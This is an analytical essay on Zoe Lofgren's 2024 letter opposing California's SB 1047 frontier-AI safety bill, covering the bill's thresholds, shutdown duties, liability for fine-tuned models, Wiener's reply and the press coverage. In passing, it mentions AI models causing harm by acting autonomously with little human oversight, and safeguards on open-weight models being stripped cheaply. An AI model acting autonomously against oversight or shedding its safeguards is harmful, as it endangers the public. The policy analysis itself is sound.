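# Zoe Lofgren's August 2024 letter to Scott Wiener opposing California's SB 1047

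## The bill and the two legislators in August 2024

On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from San Jose, wrote to Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, to oppose his bill SB 1047. The bill, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have placed safety duties on the companies that build the largest AI models. In the three-page letter, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, Lofgren urged the California legislature to "put this bill aside for further study and consideration."

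### Which models the bill covered

Wiener's bill changed many times on its way through the legislature. When Lofgren wrote, the current version was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) as amended on 3 July (the July text). It applied only to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices when training began. Training is the stage at which a computer uses a large amount of data to adjust a model's numerical parameters, called weights, and the number of operations is the usual measure of its size.

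In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. On that estimate, SB 1047 would have covered no existing model when Lofgren wrote her letter. From 2027 a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have revised the 10^26 threshold every year by regulation, while the $100 million floor would have changed only with inflation or a new law. The committee wanted an adjustable threshold because nobody knew how large a model had to be to pose a danger. Models a tenth of the size might one day prove capable of serious harm, or models at 10^26 might look harmless once others a thousand times larger existed. The European Union had set a comparable threshold at 10^25.

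A finished model can be fine-tuned, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computing than the original training. Under the July text, the amount of computing used determined who was responsible for the result. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations or more became the developer of a new covered model. With fewer operations, the result was a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The original developer's duties extended to these derivatives.

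The Assembly committee had doubts about this threshold. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens. A third party could therefore alter a model with a tiny fraction of the computing needed to shift responsibility away from the company that first trained it. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote of guaranteeing a model's safety over so wide a range. It still kept the threshold and left the Division to revise it.

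The difficulty is greatest for open-weight models, which the bill and the letter call "open-source". Some companies keep a model's weights on their own machines and sell access, while others publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The Assembly committee saw a trade-off, because independent experts can inspect an open model but bad actors can easily alter one, for instance to make deepfake pornography or targeted propaganda. Under the July text, a developer that published the weights of a covered model had the same duties as one that kept them private.

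### The harms in view

Those duties all concerned "critical harm", which the July text defined as any of the following, where a covered model or a derivative caused or enabled it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model gave precise instructions for the attacks;
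- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The entries on cyberattacks and autonomous conduct took this form only on 3 July. The June wording included any cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model caused or enabled, so requiring "precise instructions" narrowed that entry. The July change to the entry on autonomous conduct, if anything, broadened it from conduct amounting to a serious or violent felony to a longer list of crimes. The definition excluded harm from information that people could get from sources other than a covered model, and harm from a combination of software to which the covered model had not materially contributed.

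### What a developer had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer had to have protections in place against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, its operation and the operation of all derivatives "controlled by a developer". That limit matters for the later dispute over "kill switches".

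The developer also had to write and follow a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to name specific tests and the results that would be good enough, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had to explain how the tests allowed for later changes to the model, and under what conditions the developer would shut the model down. The developer would send the Frontier Model Division a copy, and a new one within ten business days of any change to the protocol.

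The bill's legal standard was "reasonable assurance". A developer that complied with its protocol had to have reasonable assurance that it would not produce a model or derivative posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The July text specified only that this did not require full or practical certainty. The Division's guidance and, in the end, the courts would have to settle how much less was enough. The Division was to draft model jury instructions that compared a developer's protocol with those of similar companies. In August, Wiener replaced this standard with "reasonable care", a more familiar standard in tort law, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

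Earlier versions of the bill exempted developers from most of these duties if they certified in advance that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this "limited duty exemption" a catch-22, since a company cannot test a model it has not yet trained. The Assembly committee accepted that the timing was confusing, but it responded by removing the exemption, so the full set of rules applied to every covered model. Wiener agreed to the change at the hearing on 18 June, according to the transcript that CalMatters published.

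Before using or releasing a covered model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, put reasonable safeguards in place, and make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that others could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the July text prohibited releasing the model or using it commercially or publicly. This ban was firmer than the one in the spring version, which required developers to "refrain" from deploying such a model. The committee thought a company could read "refrain" as a duty merely to try.

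Within 30 days of releasing a model, the developer had to certify compliance to the Division under penalty of perjury, and then again every year in a statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the weights or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. From 1 January 2028 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year. The 3 July amendments made a real concession to industry on audits. The June text would have required developers to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before each release, while the July text required only an annual audit and a report.

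In meeting these duties, a developer had to "consider" guidance from the Division, standard-setting organisations and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Lofgren described this as a duty to adhere to the guidance. NIST is a US Commerce Department agency that publishes technical standards. Its AI guidance is voluntary for companies. The main document was the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a general guide for organisations that design, build or use AI systems.

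The bill also applied to owners of large computing clusters. It required them to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down that customer's work. To qualify, a cluster needed a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about twelve days.

### Penalties, public bodies and CalCompute

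Only the state's Attorney General could sue over the safety duties. For violations from 2026 onwards, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for any later one. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages. A court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

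The July text protected employees who reported concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and its definition of "employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers. Since 3 July, the protection had also covered warnings about any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to be covered by the rest of the bill and even if the employer had broken no law. Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and give monthly updates to the person who had raised one.

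The bill would have put the Frontier Model Division in the state's Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board with seats for the open-source community, industry and academia. Besides revising the thresholds, the division would review certifications, issue guidance and publish anonymised incident reports, and it could charge developers fees to cover its costs.

The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for research into safe AI and for wider access to computing power. Lofgren supported CalCompute and the bill's whistleblower provisions. The July text provided no money for CalCompute. The California Department of Technology was to commission consultants to plan the cluster, but that section would take effect only if a later budget funded it.

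### Lofgren and Wiener

Lofgren told Wiener that she rarely wrote to the California legislature about its bills. She was writing as Ranking Member (the senior minority-party member) of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which has jurisdiction over AI. Her letter cited the committee's part in writing the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, one of the first federal AI laws. A later letter from House members to the speaker of the California Assembly credited the 2020 act with leading to NIST's risk framework. Lofgren could therefore speak with some authority about the state of federal guidance, which the bill directed developers to consider.

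Wiener had also looked to NIST. He announced SB 1047 on the day the agency launched a consortium to develop measurements and evaluations for AI, and his office said the bill would help write that work into law (*Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*). The two legislators disagreed over who should act and when. Wiener's office called Congress "paralyzed", and Wiener complained that it had not come close to passing a law of its own, according to KQED's *California lawmakers take on AI regulation with a host of bills*. Lofgren said in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024) that the issue belonged at the federal level.

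Wiener was well placed to move a large bill. He had written California's 2018 net neutrality law, and in 2024 he had just become chair of the Senate Budget Committee. In November 2026, San Francisco voters elected him to the congressional seat that Nancy Pelosi will leave in January (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*).

### The bill's progress to 7 August 2024

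The idea was almost a year old when Lofgren wrote. In September 2023 Wiener published an outline, SB 294, which already contained safety testing, liability, customer checks by cloud companies and CalCompute. It was an "intent bill", a form that California lawmakers use to collect comments before they draft the full law, as Senator Scott Wiener's office explained in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. SB 1047 itself followed on 7 February 2024. The legislative tracking page FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists these votes before August:

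| Date in 2024 | Body | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |

A total of two legislators had voted against the bill. Lofgren wrote that she had not expected it to move quickly, and the vote margins may explain why she thought it was time to step in.

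Three groups sponsored the bill, which in California politics means that they promoted it from outside the legislature. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund shares its name with the organisation behind a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice brought young people into the campaign. Economic Security California Action saw CalCompute as a way to weaken a few corporations' hold on the AI market.

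The opposition came mostly from business. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted liability to rest with users who intended harm, and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, also opposed the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken American leadership in technology. Academics were split. CalChamber (2024) circulated a warning from the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li that a kill switch would hurt students and researchers who already had far less data and computing than the big companies. On the day of Lofgren's letter, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology."

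That same day the Assembly Appropriations Committee placed SB 1047 on its suspense file, a holding list for bills above a certain cost. CapRadio's *California's suspense file shapes legislative agenda for final weeks of session* (2024) reports that the legislature's appropriations committees clear these lists twice a year and can hold a bill back without much public debate. Lofgren's request to set the bill aside therefore came when a single committee could have granted it quietly. But the committee passed the bill with amendments on 15 August, by 11 votes to 3. The full Assembly passed it on 28 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

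## What the letter argued and how it was reported

Near the start of the letter, which House Science Committee Democrats published, Lofgren wrote that she supported AI governance that guards against "demonstrable risks to public safety." Much of her case against SB 1047 depends on the word "demonstrable." She wanted lawmakers to address harms for which they had evidence, using methods that scientists had shown to work, and she thought the bill did neither. Her four sources were a research paper, a federal report, a Google blog post and a news story, and some support her claims much better than others.

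### Safety science "in its infancy"

Lofgren began with the state of the science. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out SB 1047 are underdeveloped. Developers have no standardised way to establish that a system could cause a critical harm.
2. The bill makes firms adhere to voluntary guidance from industry and NIST, and that guidance does not yet exist.
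3. The bill's liability provisions rest on the same missing guidance.
4. Requirements that run ahead of the science may therefore fail to protect the public.

The last step makes the argument about safety as well as costs to business. If nobody knows whether the tests in a developer's protocol can detect a dangerous ability, passing them proves little, but the developer can still certify its compliance and release the model. And if a careful company's model later contributed to a disaster, a court would have to decide whether the company should have run a test that no standards body had yet described.

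Lofgren cited nothing to support her view of the science, but it was not a fringe view, since the Assembly committee had also expressed doubts in June. The second and third steps of her argument are claims about the bill, which told developers to "consider" the guidance. Wiener disputed several of Lofgren's claims on 11 August in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

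### Hypothetical and demonstrated harms

Lofgren also thought the bill targeted the wrong harms. She called it "heavily skewed" toward hypothetical existential risks and complained that it largely ignored discrimination, misinformation, nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties, but ample evidence that discrimination and misinformation were already harming Californians.

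That is true, but it counts against SB 1047 only if the bill would have prevented other AI bills from passing, which Lofgren did not argue. The legislature can pass more than one AI bill a year. Newsom signed 17 in 2024, on subjects including deepfakes and labelling, according to Tony Samp of the law firm DLA Piper in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024).

For the claim about mass casualties, Lofgren cited *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. Their question was narrower than hers. They asked about "marginal risk", meaning the danger that open-weight models add to what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. They took seven kinds of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and picked one earlier study of each. Then they checked whether each study had:

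- identified the threat;
- described the risk that existed without open models;
- described the existing defences;
- given evidence of marginal risk;
- considered how easily new defences could meet it;
- stated its uncertainties and assumptions.

Six of the seven studies fell short. The one on biological weapons, for example, described a clear threat, in which people without training obtain and make a pandemic pathogen, but it did not compare a model's help with what the same people could find online. Kapoor and colleagues added that such gaps do not make a study wrong, but the study cannot show on its own that open models have made society less safe.

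The paper mostly documents a lack of good research, which Lofgren's phrase "little scientific evidence" describes fairly. Kapoor and colleagues analysed two misuses themselves. They found low risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities but judged the marginal risk of open models for sexual deepfakes to be considerable, so the paper is not a general finding of low risk. Its most direct support for Lofgren is a footnote about two studies in which language models gave no significant help, beyond what the internet offers, in finding information for a biological attack. Another footnote excludes scenarios of AI takeover, so the paper does not address existential risk of that kind.

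Lofgren put the phrase "mass casualties or harmful weapons created" in quotation marks and attached the footnote to it, but those words do not appear in the paper. They seem to be a loose paraphrase of the bill's definition of critical harm.

### Open models and kill switches

Lofgren's third argument was economic. She pointed out that many small companies use advanced models that they could never afford to build, because larger companies have published them. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices, and Llama 2 was far smaller than anything SB 1047 would have covered. Lofgren reasoned that developers would naturally stop publishing their models if they were held responsible for how others used them.

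The best evidence for this was in the paper by Kapoor and colleagues that she had already cited for something else. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor how people use them or take them back. The paper concluded that open developers would find duties over downstream use "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" to meet, and it urged policymakers to study the effects on such developers before imposing rules. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, later told Roll Call that a developer could run all the proper safety tests and still be liable after someone else had modified the model and caused harm.

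Lofgren objected to kill switches because she thought no entrepreneur would risk building a product on another firm's model if the developer "could pull the plug at any time." How far this objection applied to open-weight models depends on the bill's definition of a full shutdown, which covered only derivatives controlled by a developer.

She acknowledged that the dangers of publishing powerful models might justify such precautions. "But current evidence suggests otherwise," she wrote, citing the *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency. NTIA had examined open-weight models under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and had received 332 public comments. Lofgren wrote that NTIA advised the government to monitor these models but not restrict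 them for now. That is accurate, and NTIA (2024) gave the same advice in the title of its fact sheet.

Her summary of the evidence is less accurate. NTIA found too little evidence to establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. This supports holding off on a ban, but it does not show that open models are safe. NTIA also suggested that the government might compel audits and disclosures from developers of powerful models, open or closed, where appropriate. SB 1047 would have required both, so on this point the report was closer to the bill than Lofgren's summary suggests.

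Lofgren wrote that most of the discoveries behind modern AI came from open source and open science. Her third source, given as an example, was *Transformer*, a blog post by Uszkoreit (2017). The post introduced the Transformer, the neural network design on which most of today's language models rely. Uszkoreit, a Google engineer, described a research paper and invited readers to download a free software library and train Transformers of their own. The post is a good example of the benefits of openness, but one example cannot establish a claim about "most" discoveries. Lofgren also feared losing a different kind of release, finished models whose weights had cost a great deal to train, whereas Google had shared a method and some code.

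This part of the letter is in some tension with the part before it. Nonconsensual deepfakes were one of the real harms that Lofgren accused the bill of neglecting. They are also the harm for which Kapoor and colleagues found the strongest case against open models, because people can fine-tune a published image model to produce sexual pictures of a particular person and easily bypass any guardrails. SB 1047 would have done nothing about that, but the example makes it harder to argue that the demonstrated harms of AI have little to do with open release.

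### Would companies leave?

Lofgren then warned of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or decline to release their models in California. She said this was "not entirely speculative", pointing to Meta's decision not to release advanced multimodal models (ones that work with images, audio and video as well as text) in Europe. She attributed the decision to Europe's "precautionary rules" and cited an 18 July story in The Verge.

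Meta did decide to withhold its multimodal model from the EU, but not for the reason her argument needs. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), which broke the news on 17 July, Meta's problem was with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, rather than the AI Act. Meta wanted to train models on European users' public posts, but regulators had ordered it in June to pause the training, and it could not get a clear answer from them on how to comply. Meta still planned to launch the model in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical law but, in Meta's view, less uncertainty about how regulators would apply it. It also planned to offer a larger text-only model in the EU.

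The episode shows that a leading developer will keep a model out of a very large market when it cannot tell what the law requires. That is a reasonable worry about SB 1047, because its central standard, "reasonable assurance", left so much to later guidance and the courts. But the episode is little evidence that safety testing would drive a company away, and no evidence that companies would reincorporate. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, so a company could not have escaped it just by changing its legal address. Researchers at leading AI companies told Lovely that talk of an exodus was "complete nonsense".

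### The request for more study

Lofgren ended by exempting CalCompute and the whistleblower protections from her criticism. Neither depends on anyone being able to measure how dangerous a model is. She objected to "legislating requirements without a sound evidentiary basis" and proposed putting the bill aside for further study.

She did not say who should do the studying, or what finding would be enough to justify a law. This is the weakest part of her case. NTIA, her own source, warned that unless research and monitoring improved, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. For open-weight models that could be too late, since nobody can recall the copies. Waiting is sensible if research will settle the question in time, but Lofgren gave no reason to expect that it would.

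### Academic research and federal authority

Lofgren said little about academic research in the letter, though people commonly attribute to it the argument that SB 1047 would damage such research. She touched on the subject only in her remark about open science and in a closing phrase about "scientific development", and she mentioned no universities or students.

Fei-Fei Li argued in a Fortune commentary on 6 August that universities rely on open-weight models for teaching and research, and that restricting them would be a "death knell" for academic AI. Researchers from seven University of California campuses made a similar case in a joint statement with postdocs and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. They expected the bill to discourage the open releases they worked with, and thought its near-term exemptions for open-weight models were inadequate.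 They also called AI risk forecasting unscientific, which is close to Lofgren's first argument. CalChamber described Lofgren's letter, Li's commentary and the joint statement in a single article on 9 August, which may be one reason readers confuse them.

The other argument is that states should leave AI to Congress. In the letter, Lofgren mentioned her committee's jurisdiction over AI only to explain why she was writing, and her objections would also apply to a federal bill with the same contents. She made the federal argument openly in her statement on the veto, which House Science Committee Democrats published on 29 September. By then other opponents had been making it for weeks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, for instance, complained in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would duplicate federal efforts.

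### News coverage

The letter received little attention in the press. The legal news service Law360 published a story about the letter on the evening of 8 August, *House Rep. Wants Calif. To Pump Brakes On AI Safety Bill* (Grande, 2024). Grande described Lofgren's opposition as a "rare step" and led with her complaints about weak evidence, lost innovation and neglect of real-world harms.

A week later, on 15 August, coverage shifted to a new letter, in which Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill. The San Francisco Chronicle reported on it that day and gave Lofgren's earlier letter to Wiener half a sentence. Government Technology reprinted the report as *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. SiliconANGLE (2024), a trade publication, reported the same day that Lofgren and her colleague Ro Khanna feared the bill would harm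 innovation, and quoted Khanna on the point.

Most later reports mention Lofgren only as one name among several. TechCrunch's *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as ‘ill-informed’* listed her with Khanna and Anna Eshoo as Bay Area members who had concerns. KQED wrote that proponents of AI had "rallied" Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi to help kill the bill. Roll Call's 8 October article on the veto quoted the group letter, in which the eight members again called the science of AI safety immature and the bill skewed toward hypothetical risks. The two letters share so much language that it is easy to mistake a quotation from one for the other.

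### How opponents used the letter

Business groups took more interest in the letter. CalChamber published an accurate but incomplete summary on 9 August. The headline called Lofgren a "Leading Calif. Democrat", and her support was useful to a business lobby because Democrats control the legislature.

The same afternoon, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) applauded Lofgren and joined the opposition in a statement that borrowed her sentences. Lofgren had written that guidance from industry and NIST did not yet exist. Maria Salinas, the chamber's president, rearranged the words so that, read literally, "does not yet exist" described NIST itself. Opportunity Now San Jose, a local advocacy site, reprinted two paragraphs of the letter in *Silicon Valley Reps*. Its introduction said Lofgren had written that California could become as unattractive to AI innovators as Europe, which goes well beyond her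 single example about Meta. None of the three mentioned that she supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, or that she thought the risks of open models might justify precautions.

Pelosi cited the letter for Lofgren's standing. In her statement of 16 August, archived on Longterm Wiki as *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, she linked to the letter and identified Lofgren as the top Democrat on the committee with jurisdiction, but repeated none of her arguments. She referred readers to Li for a better approach.

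On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, citing the letter in a footnote. The Chamber claimed to share Lofgren's and Khanna's concerns about the bill's "vast scope". The Chamber and Lofgren agreed that the bill was premature and would hurt open-source AI, but Lofgren had not objected to its scope. If anything, she thought it covered too few kinds of harm. After the bill passed, CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, listed Lofgren first among the eight Democrats who wanted a veto.

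Lofgren's ties to the industry also drew criticism. In late August, Lovely examined the 20 largest career contributors to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna in The American Prospect. Leading AI companies and investors had given the three members more than $2.7 million, and software companies in industry groups that opposed the bill had given another $1.5 million. The two sums made up nearly half of what the three had received from their top contributors. Google, which opposed SB 1047, accounted for almost $1 million. Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team. Lovely quoted no response from Lofgren.

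The totals include donations from the companies' employees, and Lovely did not give a separate figure for Lofgren. They show a long relationship with the industry, as one would expect of members from Silicon Valley, but they cannot show that this relationship shaped her view of the bill. Lovely also wrote that the group letter of 15 August echoed the language of technology lobbyists. In the clearest case of copying involving the 7 August letter, the Los Angeles chamber copied from Lofgren.

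## Wiener's reply and what the bill's text said

Wiener answered on 11 August, four days after Lofgren wrote. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he offered to meet her, said her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns, and called several of her claims "factually inaccurate". The bill's July text mostly supports him on guidance and, less clearly, on shutdown. He did not respond on liability for modified models, where Lofgren's case was strongest.

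### Wiener's case for acting in 2024

Wiener denied that the bill was about science fiction. He wrote that, whatever people thought of "Terminator" scenarios, it addressed "severe and very tangible risks", such as new pathogens or cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered the same risks. OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their own models. Wiener also quoted the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens.

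All this shows that well-informed people were worried. But neither a company's warning nor an expert's forecast measures how much a model adds to what people can already do, which was the question in the paper Lofgren had cited. Wiener had a better answer in the bill itself, because the July text excluded harm from information that people could get elsewhere. Under that text, a model that only repeated what was in textbooks would not be causing a critical harm. This exclusion is close to the marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues wanted researchers to apply.

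Wiener answered Lofgren's concern that the bill neglected other harms by explaining that Congress often bundles related proposals, whereas California's legislature usually takes bills one at a time. He listed nine other bills then before the legislature, on subjects including sexual deepfakes, deceptive election material, watermarking and automated decisions. About 30 of the session's 50-odd AI bills were still pending, and some of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed those bills too. None of the nine dealt with environmental damage or job losses, which Lofgren had also raised, but they showed that California was not ignoring deepfakes, misinformation or discrimination.

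Wiener was scathing about Congress, writing that apart from the law against TikTok, it had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". California had stepped in on data privacy, social media and net neutrality, and he thought it had a duty to do so again. He was answering an argument that Lofgren made only later, when she asked the state to defer to Congress.

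Wiener replied to Lofgren's call for more study that if lawmakers waited for standards to become completely clear, "the result will be to never enact any legislation at all". This exaggerates her position, since she had not demanded complete clarity. But she had not said what findings would satisfy her, and Wiener could fairly ask how long lawmakers should wait. He added that the largest developers had already promised the White House, and governments at a summit in Seoul, to carry out safety evaluations like those in the bill. Having made those promises, the companies could hardly call the testing impossible. However, Wiener offered no evidence that the tests would catch a dangerous model.

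### Guidance: from "implement" to "consider"

Lofgren had complained that the bill made firms adhere to guidance that did not exist, which was a fair description until June. The 5 June version required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included guidance from NIST and the Frontier Model Division as well as industry best practices. The California Legislature's marked-up text for the 18 June committee hearing replaced that requirement with a duty to "consider applicable guidance" from the Division, NIST and other reputable standard-setting organisations. The new wording was in print by 20 June, seven weeks before Lofgren wrote. Her reference to guidance from industry and NIST fits the old wording better, so she may have been working from an out-of-date version.

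A duty to consider guidance is much lighter than a duty to follow it. A developer can reject a recommendation as unsuitable for its model and do something else, and if no guidance exists, it has nothing to consider. But the California Legislature's July text still required specific tests, and without guidance a developer would have had to devise them itself. The Division could also issue guidance with more specific requirements under the bill's duties. Lofgren misdescribed the duty, but she was right that a lack of guidance would make it harder for developers to comply.

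Wiener cited NIST's July 2024 draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, and the Seoul commitments as evidence against Lofgren's claim that the standards "do not yet exist", but conceded in the same passage that NIST had not issued final guidance. The draft shows that the work was further along than Lofgren implied, although it cannot give a company much confidence that its tests will satisfy a court. NIST also had more than a year to finish, since civil penalties would not begin until 2026. Wiener might have done better to rely on NIST's *Generative AI Profile*, which was published in final form in July. He cited it elsewhere in his letter for its advice to test models for dangerous weapons capabilities.

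### Could a developer switch off a downloaded model?

Wiener wrote that the bill was "clear" that developers had to be able to shut down only models in their own possession, but the text was less clear than he claimed. The July version's definition of a full shutdown listed the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Only the last entry mentioned control. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so under that entry a developer had no duty to shut down a copy that a stranger had downloaded. But that copy was also, in ordinary language, "a covered model", and the middle entry made no exception for it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank, rejected several of the opponents' claims about the bill but found this one "more ambiguous". The middle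 entry seemed to include models that developers had published and could no longer control.

The June amendments had created the problem. The 5 June version had limited shutdown to machines in the "custody, control, or possession" of the developer or of a computing cluster's operator. The Assembly committee then rewrote the definition to simplify it, and assured the open-source community that it could "rest easy". The committee's intention was clear, and a court that looked at this history would probably have agreed with Wiener. In August he added "controlled by a developer" to the middle entry as well, which settled the question.

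Lofgren's worry about start-ups therefore had some basis in the bill's wording but none in its purpose. A start-up that rents access to a closed model depends on the developer's goodwill with or without a law. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down models under a customer's control if that customer used enough computing to train a covered model. Neither letter mentioned this rule, which could have affected a company running a downloaded model on rented machines, but only if it rented on an enormous scale.

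### Who answered for a modified model

Suppose a developer spends $150 million on 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model and publishes the weights. Two firms download the model. Firm A fine-tunes it with 1 × 10^25 operations and Firm B with 4 × 10^25, at the same price per operation. The July text's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations falls between the two amounts.

| Model | Operations | Cost | Status under the July text | Who had a developer's duties |
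|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 × 10^26 | $150 million | Covered model | Original developer |
| Firm A's version | 1 × 10^25 | $7.5 million | Derivative | Original developer |
| Firm B's version | 4 × 10^25 | $30 million | New covered model | Firm B |

Firm A could spend $7.5 million changing the model without taking on any of a developer's duties, although ordinary civil and criminal law would still apply to it. The original developer had to allow for versions like Firm A's in its own tests and safeguards, and could not publish the model if those versions posed an unreasonable risk. The developer also could not use a licence to pass the responsibility to Firm A, because the July text voided contract terms that shifted liability to users in return for access.

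Firm B took on the full set of duties for its own version. But before that, the original developer's protocol had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model with hazardous capabilities.

None of this would have made the original developer automatically liable for what Firm A did. The Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its own duties, for instance by skipping tests or ignoring a bad result. A developer that tested properly for the effects of fine-tuning and reasonably judged the remaining risk acceptable could have complied with the bill even if Firm A's version later contributed to a disaster.

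Safeguards on a published model do not last. According to Brookings, determined people could strip them from the leading open-weight models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model was dangerous without its safeguards, its developer could be sure of complying only by keeping the weights private. The bill's supporters could accept that result for a dangerous model, but Lofgren feared that developers would also hold back harmless ones because they could not be sure how a court would judge the risk. She had good reason to fear this, since the bill's July text kept the fine-tuning threshold that the Assembly committee had doubted.

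Wiener did not address this. He wrote that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million, or derivatives "overhauled at significant expense", and so did not apply to start-ups. Those limits protected start-ups from direct duties, but they could still lose the free models they built on. He also did not address the NTIA report.

Wiener also did not mention Meta's decision to withhold a model from Europe. He answered the general warning about companies leaving by recalling that opponents had made similar predictions about California's data privacy law, which proved false. He added that moving away would not help a company that still did business in California. This weakens the comparison with Meta, although Wiener did not draw the connection. Meta could avoid its difficulty in Europe by withholding one product there, but on Wiener's account, a company that withheld a model from Californians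 would still have had to comply if it did any other business in the state.

### How quickly the bill moved

Wiener found it "somewhat puzzling" that Lofgren thought the bill was moving quickly. He pointed to the outline he had published almost a year earlier and the votes the bill had passed since. The California Legislature lists nine versions in print by 3 July, which supports him. The process was slow and very public by the usual standards of a state legislature.

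The disputed provisions were much newer, however. The duty to consider guidance, the reworded shutdown definition and the rules on derivatives all dated from June, so anyone who had studied the bill in May would have had to read it again. Lofgren would have had a stronger argument if she had complained that the text kept changing.

### The amendments of 15 August

The bill's text changed again when the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the changes followed talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Several of the changes related to Lofgren's objections, whether or not her letter influenced them.

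Under the new standard of "reasonable care", a court would ask whether the developer had acted as a reasonable person would in its position. The bill now listed factors to consider, including the quality of the developer's protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers. Brookings expected the change to bring less rigour in safety but more legal certainty. Developers would also record specific tests before releasing a model instead of naming them before training it, a modest concession to the view that the science was immature. Calvin explained that testing is often iterative and developers may not know in advance which tests they will need.

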